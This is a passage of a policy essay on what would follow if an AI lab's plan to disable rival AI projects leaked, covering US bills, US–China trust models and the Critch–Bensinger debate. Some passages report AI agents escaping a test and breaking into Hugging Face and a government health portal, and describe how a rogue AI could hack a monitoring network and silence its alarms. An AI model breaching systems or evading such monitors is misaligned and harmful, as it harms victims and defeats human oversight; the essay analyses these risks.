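In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the breach probably didn't prompt it.

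Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a fairly easy time in Washington that summer. When reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings with legislators, he answered "not really", according to notes that thezvi quotes. Altman said OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model involved. He was open to mandatory testing of models before release but thought the details mattered a lot.

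Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, or cut off customers' access to it, when the government asks or in a crisis. Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the problem the bill was meant to solve.

As thezvi points out, the bill has several gaps. The maximum fine is around $20 million a day, which a company could easily afford if obeying meant losing its main product. Coverage depends on the revenue a model has already earned, so a new model would be exempt on its first day, which may be its most dangerous. The bill also leaves out models released for anyone to download, because nobody can switch those off.

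Another bipartisan pair, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, introduced the broader FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, give the government an emergency shutdown power, and permanently prevent states from making their own rules in this area. Both bills deal with advanced AI in general, and neither singles out OpenAI for punishment.

Intent is one likely reason why a disagreement about contract terms led to a ban while a break-in led only to bills. OpenAI said nobody had ordered the attack, so officials could treat it as a failure of competence, whereas Anthropic had made a deliberate choice and defended it in public. Intent also matters in law, because prosecutors would struggle to charge a company with deliberate damage if its agents had acted against its wishes.

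Convenience may also partly explain the choice of response. Hegseth could exclude a supplier on his own authority, and the Pentagon had a direct grievance as Anthropic's customer. Nobody had an equally quick way to deal with a company whose agents had escaped during a test, so legislators began creating one.

A less flattering explanation is that the government favoured OpenAI over Anthropic. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI within days of breaking with Anthropic, and the Washington Examiner notes that the Pentagon already had one with Elon Musk's xAI. If this explanation is right, a lab's treatment after exposure would depend heavily on its political connections.

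These two episodes are too few to show how much each reason contributed, but most of the reasons would count against a lab caught in an attempt. The lab would have acted deliberately, the victim could press for charges, and prosecutors would have a law that fits. A lab whose memo leaked might be treated more gently, especially if it had friends in the government and quickly dismissed the person who wrote it.

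### Whether the whole group would suffer

Hegseth's announcement attacked both Anthropic and effective altruism, the movement that FTX's founder had supported. He accused the company of hiding behind the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". A leaked pivotal-act plan would make such attacks easier, because officials could present the plan as the natural result of the movement's ideas.

Safety-minded actors already have opponents, even without an exposed plan. Sacks's charge of fear-mongering is one example. In 2025 OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk to subpoena nonprofits that had criticised it. Leading the Future, a well-funded political group that opposes strict AI regulation, says it is fighting a network of nonprofits, lobbyists, media outlets and technology executives whom it calls "doomers", according to thezvi's account of a Politico interview. OpenAI and Leading the Future aren't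 governments, but they would have strong reason to show a leaked memo to government officials.

Even so, there is little sign so far that governments are sanctioning safety-minded actors as a class. The government's measures against Anthropic didn't extend to MIRI or the many smaller research groups. A procurement ban can't do much to a nonprofit that sells nothing, and Lin's ruling shows that courts may protect people whom the government punishes for their opinions. A nonprofit would be more likely to face investigations and legal bills, or to lose its access to officials.

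Engadget reports that Anthropic's peers Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also filed briefs supporting it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists other supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

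A lab with an exposed plan to disable its rivals would lose much of that support. OpenAI and Google could defend Anthropic because they feared the government might treat them the same way. They would be unlikely to file briefs for a company that had planned to break into their data centres, and their engineers might be the government's best witnesses. Smaller safety groups would face a difficult choice, since defending the lab's legal rights could look like approval of its plan.

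### Whether a crackdown would slow AI

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want governments to restrict AI, so they might welcome a crackdown. The Hugging Face break-in lends this view some support, since it led politicians from both parties to propose emergency shutdown powers. thezvi, who also worries about such catastrophes, wrote that he was "all in favor" of the Kill Switch Act. A deliberate attack by one lab on another would be more alarming and might produce stronger laws.

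If the government punished only the lab responsible, AI development would continue at other labs. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it went to other suppliers. It had already told the company that it had many, and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. Shutting down a safety-minded lab would similarly send its customers, and probably many of its engineers, to its competitors. Some competitors might slow down for a while after losing a rival they were racing against, but others would see an opportunity.

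Government action against safety-minded actors as a group would be worse from the objector's point of view. It would discredit or exhaust the people who had been asking for general limits, and lobbyists against such limits would face less opposition.

Only restrictions on advanced AI in general could achieve what the objector wants, and the measures that followed the break-in are modest. The Kill Switch Act would let the government stop companies from running a model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a more powerful one. The White House Accord that leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary. A more frightening incident could lead to tougher rules, but a government alarmed by one lab's attack on another might focus on preventing sabotage or taking control of the most powerful systems. It could do both without slowing development.

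Legislators writing those rules would need technical advice on how to prevent a catastrophe. Many of the people who have thought hardest about this belong to the circles that produced the arguments for pivotal acts. After an attempt was exposed, officials might reasonably hesitate to consult them, or might discount their advice.

The objection also doesn't give anyone a reason to plan a pivotal act. The Hugging Face break-in prompted bills even though no lab had plotted against another, so general restrictions don't depend on a scandal of that kind. Someone who took the objection to its limit might consider staging a failed attack to frighten legislators into acting. That would be both a crime and a deception, and if investigators discovered it, people would find the next genuine warning about AI much harder to believe.

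## Whether distrust would close off treaties

If an American lab's pivotal-act plan leaked, foreign governments could rarely prosecute the lab, but they would have a reason to refuse to sign treaties with the United States. A pivotal act has to stop every advanced AI project, so the plan would involve attacking Chinese labs too. According to Premise 4, states would then be less willing to restrain AI together or to take advice from people who want them to.

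### The trust dilemma

Suppose the United States and China would both prefer that nobody build superintelligence, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Each will hold back only if it expects the other to, a situation called a trust dilemma. Kydd defines trust as an expectation of reciprocity, which fits this case well, and he analysed the Cold War in similar terms in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a state can cooperate with a partner it doubts as long as its trust stays above a minimum level, which depends on what the state stands to gain and lose.

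In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so it would race even against a partner it trusted completely. A leaked plan would therefore have no voluntary restraint to undermine.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. People who want to race for it usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might go to war to stop the project. The technology would also have to improve extremely fast, which makes losing control of it more likely, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer not to build superintelligence, provided its rival didn't build it either.

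Some illustrative numbers show how a leak could matter. They are not estimates. Each entry is the value of an outcome to one of the two states:

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other side will keep the agreement. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means when p is above a trust threshold of 2/3.

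In this example, China starts with a probability of 0.8 that the United States is a trustworthy partner, so it restrains itself. Then a pivotal-act plan leaks, and Chinese officials judge that such a leak is five times as likely if the United States is untrustworthy as if it is trustworthy. The odds that the United States is trustworthy fall from 4:1 to 4:5, a probability of 0.44. Racing is now the better choice for China, and the United States will race as well once it expects this. Each side then gets a payoff of 2, instead of the 4 it would have got from mutual restraint.

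Inspection could prevent this outcome. The worst result in the table is 0, for a state that holds back while its rival secretly races ahead. If inspectors caught the rival early, the state that held back would have time to respond, and its payoff might rise from 0 to 1.5. Restraint would then be worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), and the threshold would drop to 1/3. China's trust would still be only 0.44, but that is above the new threshold.

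The result depends on how damning the evidence is:

| How much likelier the evidence is from an untrustworthy partner | Trust afterwards | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.73 | Restraint survives | Restraint survives |
| 5 times | 0.44 | Restraint collapses | Restraint survives |
| 20 times | 0.17 | Restraint collapses | Restraint collapses |

An ambiguous memo might belong near the top of this table and a caught attempt near the bottom. Both sides' trust also has to stay above the threshold. An American president who was sure of his own good intentions might still race if he thought the leak had persuaded China to race.

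### How much trust restraint needs

The 2/3 threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone, which lower the threshold to 1/9. To bring trust down from 0.8 to that level, evidence would have to be 32 times likelier to come from an untrustworthy partner than from a trustworthy one, and most leaked memos would not be that strong. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

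Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction. Such a state would race, because it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China wouldn't build one. Katzke and Futerman use this example to show how a state that cares about survival could still risk it by racing, before they consider the other dangers of a race. But some officials in both countries may well think like this, and trust between the two countries is already too low for a treaty.

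Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that nobody has yet peer-reviewed, offer a more systematic way of telling when trust matters. In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The best choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how certain the states are of what it takes to build superintelligence. Different combinations produce four situations:

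- In "Safe Harmony", both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In "Preemption", both race, even if they know that this will probably end in ruin.
- In "Trust", both would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will take advantage.
- In "Subversion", the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

Premise 4 applies most directly to "Trust". In "Safe Harmony" a leak would do little harm, because each state has its own reasons to pause, and in "Preemption" there is no restraint to lose. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited but expect it to grow as more people fear losing control of AI. If they are right, a leak today would do less damage to treaties than one in a few years, when a treaty might otherwise be possible.

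A leak could also leave states unwilling to pause even if trust were restored. Roussel and colleagues find that states need less fear of catastrophe to pause when the winner's advantage is small. They include hostility in that advantage, since losing to a hostile winner is worse than losing to a friendly one. Rivals would take a plan to disable every other project as a sign that losing would be very bad, and they might conclude that they had to race whatever they thought of American promises.

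### Enmity and caution

Distrust can do harm even when no treaty was ever likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of this in 2016, in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution is also the probability that its AI will be safe.

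The model measures enmity, e, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own. At 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe. If there are n teams, and nobody knows anyone's ability except that it falls somewhere between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, each team's best level of caution is:

μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams and μ equal to 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives full caution and a safe AI. An enmity of 0.8 gives a caution of about 0.63, and at an enmity of 1 the winner's AI has an even chance of being safe. The teams in this model take risks because they badly want to avoid losing, even though none of them wants a catastrophe.

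A team would presumably feel more enmity toward a competitor if it learned that the competitor intended to shut it down. The model therefore supports Critch's prediction that rivals would respond to a pivotal-act plan by racing harder and taking more risks, though it doesn't show how much the enmity would rise. If American and Chinese leaders already regard each other's victory as a disaster, a leak would add little to their enmity.

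The model also complicates the case for inspection. As Roussel and colleagues note, Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely. Inspections would calm both sides if they confirmed that nobody is building superintelligence, but might alarm them if they revealed that a rival was six months behind.

### Whether a lab's plan would count against its government

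A leaked memo would be evidence about a company, but the United States would be the party to a treaty. If Chinese officials thought the memo was not evidence about the U.S. government, their trust in it would stay at 0.8.

International law gives governments some reason to distinguish a state from the private actors within it. A state generally isn't responsible for what private people do unless it directs them, controls them or adopts their conduct as its own. But it has a duty not to knowingly let them use its territory to harm other states. Governments have insisted on that duty even when they accepted that the other state had not ordered the harm. After criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American east coast, in 2021, President Biden said he had no evidence of Russian government involvement, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with hackers on its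 soil.

AI has begun to cause similar incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. China would find a deliberate attack on a Chinese lab much harder to excuse, especially because American defence and intelligence agencies are customers of the leading American labs. Chinese officials might doubt that such a lab had acted without the government's knowledge.

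Even if Chinese officials believed that the US government hadn't known about a lab's plan, they might still hesitate to sign a treaty. A government keeps an agreement to restrain AI by controlling its own companies. If a lab could prepare an attack on foreign competitors without US officials noticing, those officials might also miss a forbidden training run. China could therefore think the United States honest and still doubt that it could keep its promises.

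Much would therefore depend on what the American government did next. Kydd argues that a state can rebuild trust through costly signals, gestures that would demand too great a sacrifice from an untrustworthy state. His main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deep cuts in missiles and withdrew from Afghanistan. After a leak, the United States could send such signals by prosecuting the executives, closing the lab's data centres and letting foreign investigators see the evidence. If it quietly took over the lab's technology instead, China could reasonably conclude that the plan now had military backing.

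### Three Cold War and post-Cold War precedents

In 1960 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France arranged to meet in Paris to discuss Berlin and a ban on nuclear tests. On 1 May, two weeks before the summit, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The United States claimed that it was a weather research aircraft that had strayed off course. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the pilot had been captured alive, and President Eisenhower admitted that he had authorised such flights. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed.

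Soviet radar had tracked U-2 flights since 1956, and Moscow had protested about them in private, so Khrushchev learned little about American spying from the 1960 crash. But the crash made the flights public, the Americans lied about them, and their president then took personal responsibility, which made it much harder for Khrushchev to carry on as before. A leaked pivotal-act plan could have the same effect on a government that had long suspected such a plan existed.

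The exposure of the U-2 flights ruined the summit and soured relations, but it may not have prevented a treaty. The two sides were far apart on Berlin, so the summit might have failed anyway. Negotiators in Geneva continued to discuss a test ban, and both countries kept to an informal pause in testing until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961.

The Cuban missile crisis followed a worse deception. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba while assuring Washington that it was supplying only defensive weapons. American aircraft photographed the missiles in October, and the superpowers were close to nuclear war for almost two weeks. Yet in June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

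An advocate of pivotal acts might find this reassuring, since an alarming breach of trust came shortly before two successful agreements. One explanation is that the crisis made both sides far more afraid of an uncontrolled arms race. In the worked example, if fear lowered the value of a mutual race from 2 to 0.5, the trust threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, the same reduction that inspection produced.

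The agreements of 1963 also required very little trust. Each country could detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests from abroad. The test ban treaty allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect that way, because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to permit. A hotline doesn't require much trust either, and distrustful states have the most use for one.

It would be reckless to expect a failed pivotal act to have the same good result. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared a war that would have destroyed both countries, and each then kept his side of the bargain that ended the crisis. An attack on a data centre might make leaders more afraid of the lab's country than of superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would also be harder to check from outside than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests.

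The United Nations commission UNSCOM is a more worrying precedent because it concerns trust in inspectors. It searched for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles after the 1991 Gulf War, and member governments lent it much of its staff and equipment. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications. Iraq had complained of spying for years, and the reports gave it evidence.

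The reports badly damaged UNSCOM's standing, but they did not end the inspections by themselves. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM from the start, and the inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. UNSCOM never went back. The United Nations replaced it with a new body that employed its own inspectors, and Iraq kept them out until November 2002, when Iraq faced the threat of invasion. For almost four years, outsiders had to guess about weapons that Iraq no longer had, as American investigators found after the 2003 war.

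In the worked example, inspection allows restraint to survive a loss of trust. If states distrust the inspectors too, they won't admit them, so the threshold returns to 2/3 and restraint collapses. Even honest inspectors may learn things that would help an attacker. Katzke and Futerman discuss research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security.

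*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes other cases in which exposure led to tougher agreements. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran had a secret nuclear programme. After years of sanctions and negotiation, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in 2015. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union violated it in secret until defectors revealed its weapons programme. Distrust doesn't always prevent agreements, but it makes states demand more intrusive ones, which take longer to negotiate. The Iranian deal came thirteen years after the exposure, and if superintelligence is closer than that, a similar delay could be as bad as a refusal.

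### Safety researchers as advisers and inspectors

Governments committed all three breaches, and none of those governments had to rely on experts from the group that had caused the trouble. Negotiators of an AI treaty might have to, because they would depend on the same small circle of experts as legislators. According to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it would ban.

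The draft comes from MIRI. One of its authors, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote a survey of verification methods with Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Neither work advocates sabotage by a lab. But a Chinese official who had just read a leaked pivotal-act plan might notice that people from the institute best known for saying somebody must stop all other AI projects had also written instructions for finding every large data centre in the world.

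That worry has a real basis. The draft would have governments locate existing AI chips, track new ones and concentrate them in monitored facilities. This would produce a list of locations that a saboteur would also want. Inspectors would also need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. If a government believed even a few people in the inspection system were sympathetic to pivotal acts, it would have good reason to keep all inspectors out.

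*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a partner could plant backdoors in infrastructure that two countries develop together, or learn sensitive information. It still finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly tested nuclear verification methods together during the Cold War.

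American and Chinese AI researchers often work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. Universities already ask researchers to check who their partners are and whether those partners have military links. If a pivotal-act plan or attempt were exposed, researchers would presumably also check for links to the organization responsible, and their distrust could spread to people who had never worked there.

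Governments could avoid some of this problem by choosing inspectors who aren't safety researchers. The United States trained its own officials to inspect Soviet nuclear sites. The MIRI draft also emphasizes independent checks by the United States and China. Each could send people it trusted, though the host country would still have to let them in. Safety researchers may be more important as designers of the system than as inspectors. A government can have its own experts test a method of monitoring chips, even if it distrusts the inventor.

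Warnings about danger are harder to test. Officials who hear that a new AI system could escape human control often can't verify the claim, so they must decide whether the person making it is sincere. If people who had made the same claim were found to be planning a pivotal act, officials would be more inclined to see the claim as an excuse for holding other countries back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail. Losing that research would therefore be a serious setback, even for someone who expects no treaty.

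### The US–China dialogue and the draft treaty

The United States and China had already cooperated a little on AI. Bucknall and colleagues mention official talks in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents made a new agreement after a summit in Washington in September 2026. According to the Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with talks in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

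US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he added in November that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

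None of this restricts what either country may build. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the presidents promised more cooperation on AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gives no details.

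Many things besides a pivotal-act plan could prevent a treaty. Xi and Trump, for example, seem to have different goals. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which annoyed China.

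An incident channel would probably survive a leak because it requires so little trust. It might even be useful after a caught attempt, when American officials could use it to tell China that the lab had acted alone and that they had shut it down, though this would help only if China believed them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that AI incidents may be research accidents or deliberate attacks. If a government used the channel to pass off an attack as an accident and was found out, the other side would have almost no reason to believe its next warning.

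Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because its public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest it and the idea comes largely from American sources. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold. A leaked American plan to build powerful AI first and disable everyone else's would give people in Beijing who want to race an unusually good argument. Rendall and colleagues also think that officials may currently dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. A leak could make military action more tempting because the research would no longer look harmless.

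The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, is an example of the kind of treaty the world could lose. It would ban anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit, so the ban would affect systems much like those companies had already released. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

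The draft assumes that the parties won't trust each other, and that China and the United States will suspect each other of hiding chips, which is why so much of it concerns verification. If a verification system were already running, it might withstand a leaked memo, much as restraint survived in the worked example.

But it is not running, and the technology for much of it doesn't exist. Scher and Thiergart found that physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately, but most other methods need years of research. These include chips that report their own location, and secure processors that could monitor what a chip is doing without revealing secrets. For the next few years, states that wanted to make up for lost trust would have to rely mainly on sending inspectors into each other's data centres. They would be especially reluctant to allow this after a plan to disable those data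 centres had been exposed.

The draft acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it, and proposes building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US–China dialogue could become one of those measures. A leak at that stage would come before any inspectors were in place to compensate for the distrust it caused, and the two governments would have little to lose by walking away.

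## Whether the cooperative route is worth protecting

A lab that expects no treaty will see little loss in ruining the chance of one. Whether it is mistaken depends on premise 5, the claim that agreements offer a better way out of the acute risk period than a pivotal act. If that premise is false, a lab could be right to act even if it lost as much trust as its critics predict. People who reject the premise mostly think that cooperation will fail, and some also doubt that it would be gentler than a pivotal act.

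### Critch's "AI immune system"

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions and states bring about the same large change in steps. His example, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure and gains a network of emitters that can disable electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse. The emitters physically shut down any infrastructure that appears to be running a rogue AI.

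If one institution imposed all this on everybody else, it would be carrying out a pivotal act. Critch instead imagines several companies and states sharing the work, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. The finished network might be identical, but he thinks the shared version would be safer. He admits that it would involve solving "a ton of coordination problems".

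He also asks readers to assume that such a network would make humanity safe, which is doubtful. One commenter pointed out that computers would have to do most of the monitoring, since people couldn't watch every machine on Earth. A program that can recognise a rogue AI must take in complicated data from untrusted systems and receive regular updates, so an AI with superhuman hacking skills could probably break into it. The AI might then keep the alarm silent until it had disabled the emitters or moved out of their range.

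Another commenter thought the emitters would in practice resemble missiles with small warheads, and asked how often the system would fire one by mistake. The commenter also asked what the system would do about a rogue AI in China or Russia if those countries hadn't agreed to the plan.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky complained more broadly that a proposal sounds milder when its author leaves the details vague. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". He asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters and monitor every computer, and the violence it would use against countries that refused. Until Critch was more specific, nobody could judge whether he had a less frightening proposal.

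This is a fair criticism of the example. If a country refused to host emitters, the others would have to either force it to host them or leave rogue AI a refuge. Critch says a process is easier than an act partly because it doesn't keep alarming people, but a network that can destroy any data centre would alarm anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

The criticism does less to weaken the argument about trust. People accept a good deal of coercion from tax inspectors and the police when they know the rules and can challenge a decision. A lab caught attempting a pivotal act loses trust because it breaks limits its rivals were relying on. A treaty that let inspectors seize chips would also be coercive, but a state that had signed it could not call the seizure a betrayal.

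### Who should hold the power to shut down AI

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch argues that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware quickly in an emergency, for instance if an AGI had escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation was building one unsafely. He prefers electromagnetic pulses to explosives because they do less damage to everything else. But he rejects the idea that AGI labs should plan to build these weapons, because a lab would be using an AGI to invade other people's property, and the AGI might be deceiving its makers.

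Advocates of pivotal acts argue that if the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. Critch would instead say "if the world allows" them to continue. This small change is important because a lab that thinks everything depends on what it allows will look for something it can do alone, whereas the world can also act through legislatures and armies.

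Public authorisation would remove part of the trust problem. Suppose a legislature gave an agency the power to shut down runaway AI, published the conditions for using it and let companies appeal. A lab could then find out what would trigger a shutdown and avoid doing it. Using the power within those agreed limits wouldn't be an integrity breach. The AI Kill Switch Act is a modest version of this.

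But authorisation by one state does little to reassure another. Chinese officials would rightly regard American emitters as weapons, whether a lab or a government department owned them, because the emitters would work on Chinese data centres too. To give Chinese labs the protection that American labs would get from American law, an agreement would have to include China and probably give it some control over when anyone could use the emitters.

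If a lab prepared an attack in secret and only then asked for permission, it would already have shown that it was willing to prepare without permission. A government that then hired the lab to run its emergency system would attract much of the same suspicion.

A commenter on the April post objected on more practical grounds that someone who expects AGI to kill everyone, and sees that most institutions don't care, gains nothing by saying the problem is a job for the United Nations. "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan, the commenter wrote. Critch had accused advocates of pivotal acts of wrongly assuming that a lab must do everything itself. The commenter replied that the advocates had made no such error and were just much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act. If so, the two sides disagree mainly about how likely those institutions are to be persuaded.

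### Bensinger's case for keeping the option open

Rob Bensinger gave the fullest reply to Critch. He liked the idea of using AGI to make digital copies of the best human thinkers, running thousands of them at high speed, and having them watch the world's AI projects and intervene only where something dangerous was about to happen. He wasn't attached to destroying anything, and he would choose a process over an act if a search for options showed that the process was more likely to succeed. But he guessed that humanity would need something more sudden, and he didn't want to rule that out in advance.

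Bensinger worried mainly about delay. He expected that once some group worked out how to build AGI, an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless somebody completed a pivotal act or process first. In his view, careful projects would already be slower than careless ones, and each additional institution with a say would slow them further and add another point at which the plan could fail. He supported friendly ways of slowing the whole field but opposed slowing the most careful project while it was building and using its AGI.

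He also thought that "safer" could mean either less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. That prevented any harm the tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a lab that refuses to attack anyone can't cause a disaster by attacking, but a competitor's AI might destroy the world the following year.

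Bensinger's objection about stigma bears most directly on trust. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act shouldn't stigmatize the subject, because if the act did prove necessary, people would rush into it at the last minute when they could have spent decades thinking it through. He wanted capable people to debate the options openly and assign probabilities to them, and he thought many were already hiding their real views.

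The argument about lost trust does have a drawback. If a leaked plan is so damaging, and outsiders can't easily tell planning from discussion, a cautious lab will discourage its staff from writing about pivotal acts at all, and it might then never hear the reasons against them. Critch, for example, had to describe attacks on other labs in some detail to explain why planning them would backfire.

Still, Bensinger's point is a much better defense of discussing pivotal acts than of planning them. Researchers can publish arguments about when a pivotal act would be justified without any lab assigning engineers to one, just as academics write about pre-emptive war without preparing an invasion. Open debate also gives a lab less to hide. A leaked memo that repeats published arguments is less shocking than one that reveals them for the first time, although a memo with a target list would be shocking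 regardless.

### Kulveit's answers

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Bensinger that talk of pivotal acts narrows the options people consider. The strict definition excludes, for example, a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. It also excludes small changes that might together alter how everyone behaves. A person looking for one decisive act would reject each as too weak and might never ask what they could achieve together.

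Kulveit traced much of the disagreement to assumptions about continuity. People who expect AI abilities to jump suddenly tend to expect that only a sudden act can save the world. *Continuity Assumptions* describes a "Discrete World" in which alignment techniques that work on weak systems fail on strong ones, with no warning in between. Kulveit also thought the probability of catastrophe mattered, since people nearly certain of doom will accept gambles that more hopeful people refuse.

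Bensinger denied that either assumption explained his view. He said he had no general belief in sudden jumps, but that AGI would be a new invention, and nobody expects a washing machine to be continuous with a chariot. He also compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock, and did not think of it as a gamble.

Kulveit's impression was that the stigma on LessWrong fell on gentler proposals rather than on pivotal acts. He thought many people there believed in sudden turns and pivotal acts, and treated gentler proposals as unworkable or too optimistic. He agreed that people in the wider world would be suspicious of many pivotal-act proposals if they paid attention, which is some support for premise 2 from a person who knew the community well.

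Both men gave estimates of 2–5%, but for different claims:

- Kulveit guessed that there was a 2–5% chance that pivotal acts, planned as such in the way most people on LessWrong imagined them, would turn out to be the solution.
- Bensinger put the chance that pivotal processes would be how the future is saved at 2–5%, on the condition that it is saved at all. He thought that a large majority of humanity's hope lay in a pivotal act.

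So Kulveit didn't give an attempted act a 2–5% chance of working, nor did Bensinger give a treaty those odds. Someone who shared Bensinger's view and gave humanity a 20% chance of surviving would put the chance of survival by way of a pivotal process at only 0.4% to 1%.

Events in 2026 gave some support to Critch's suggestion that labs could win outsiders' help by showing them surprising capabilities. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper.

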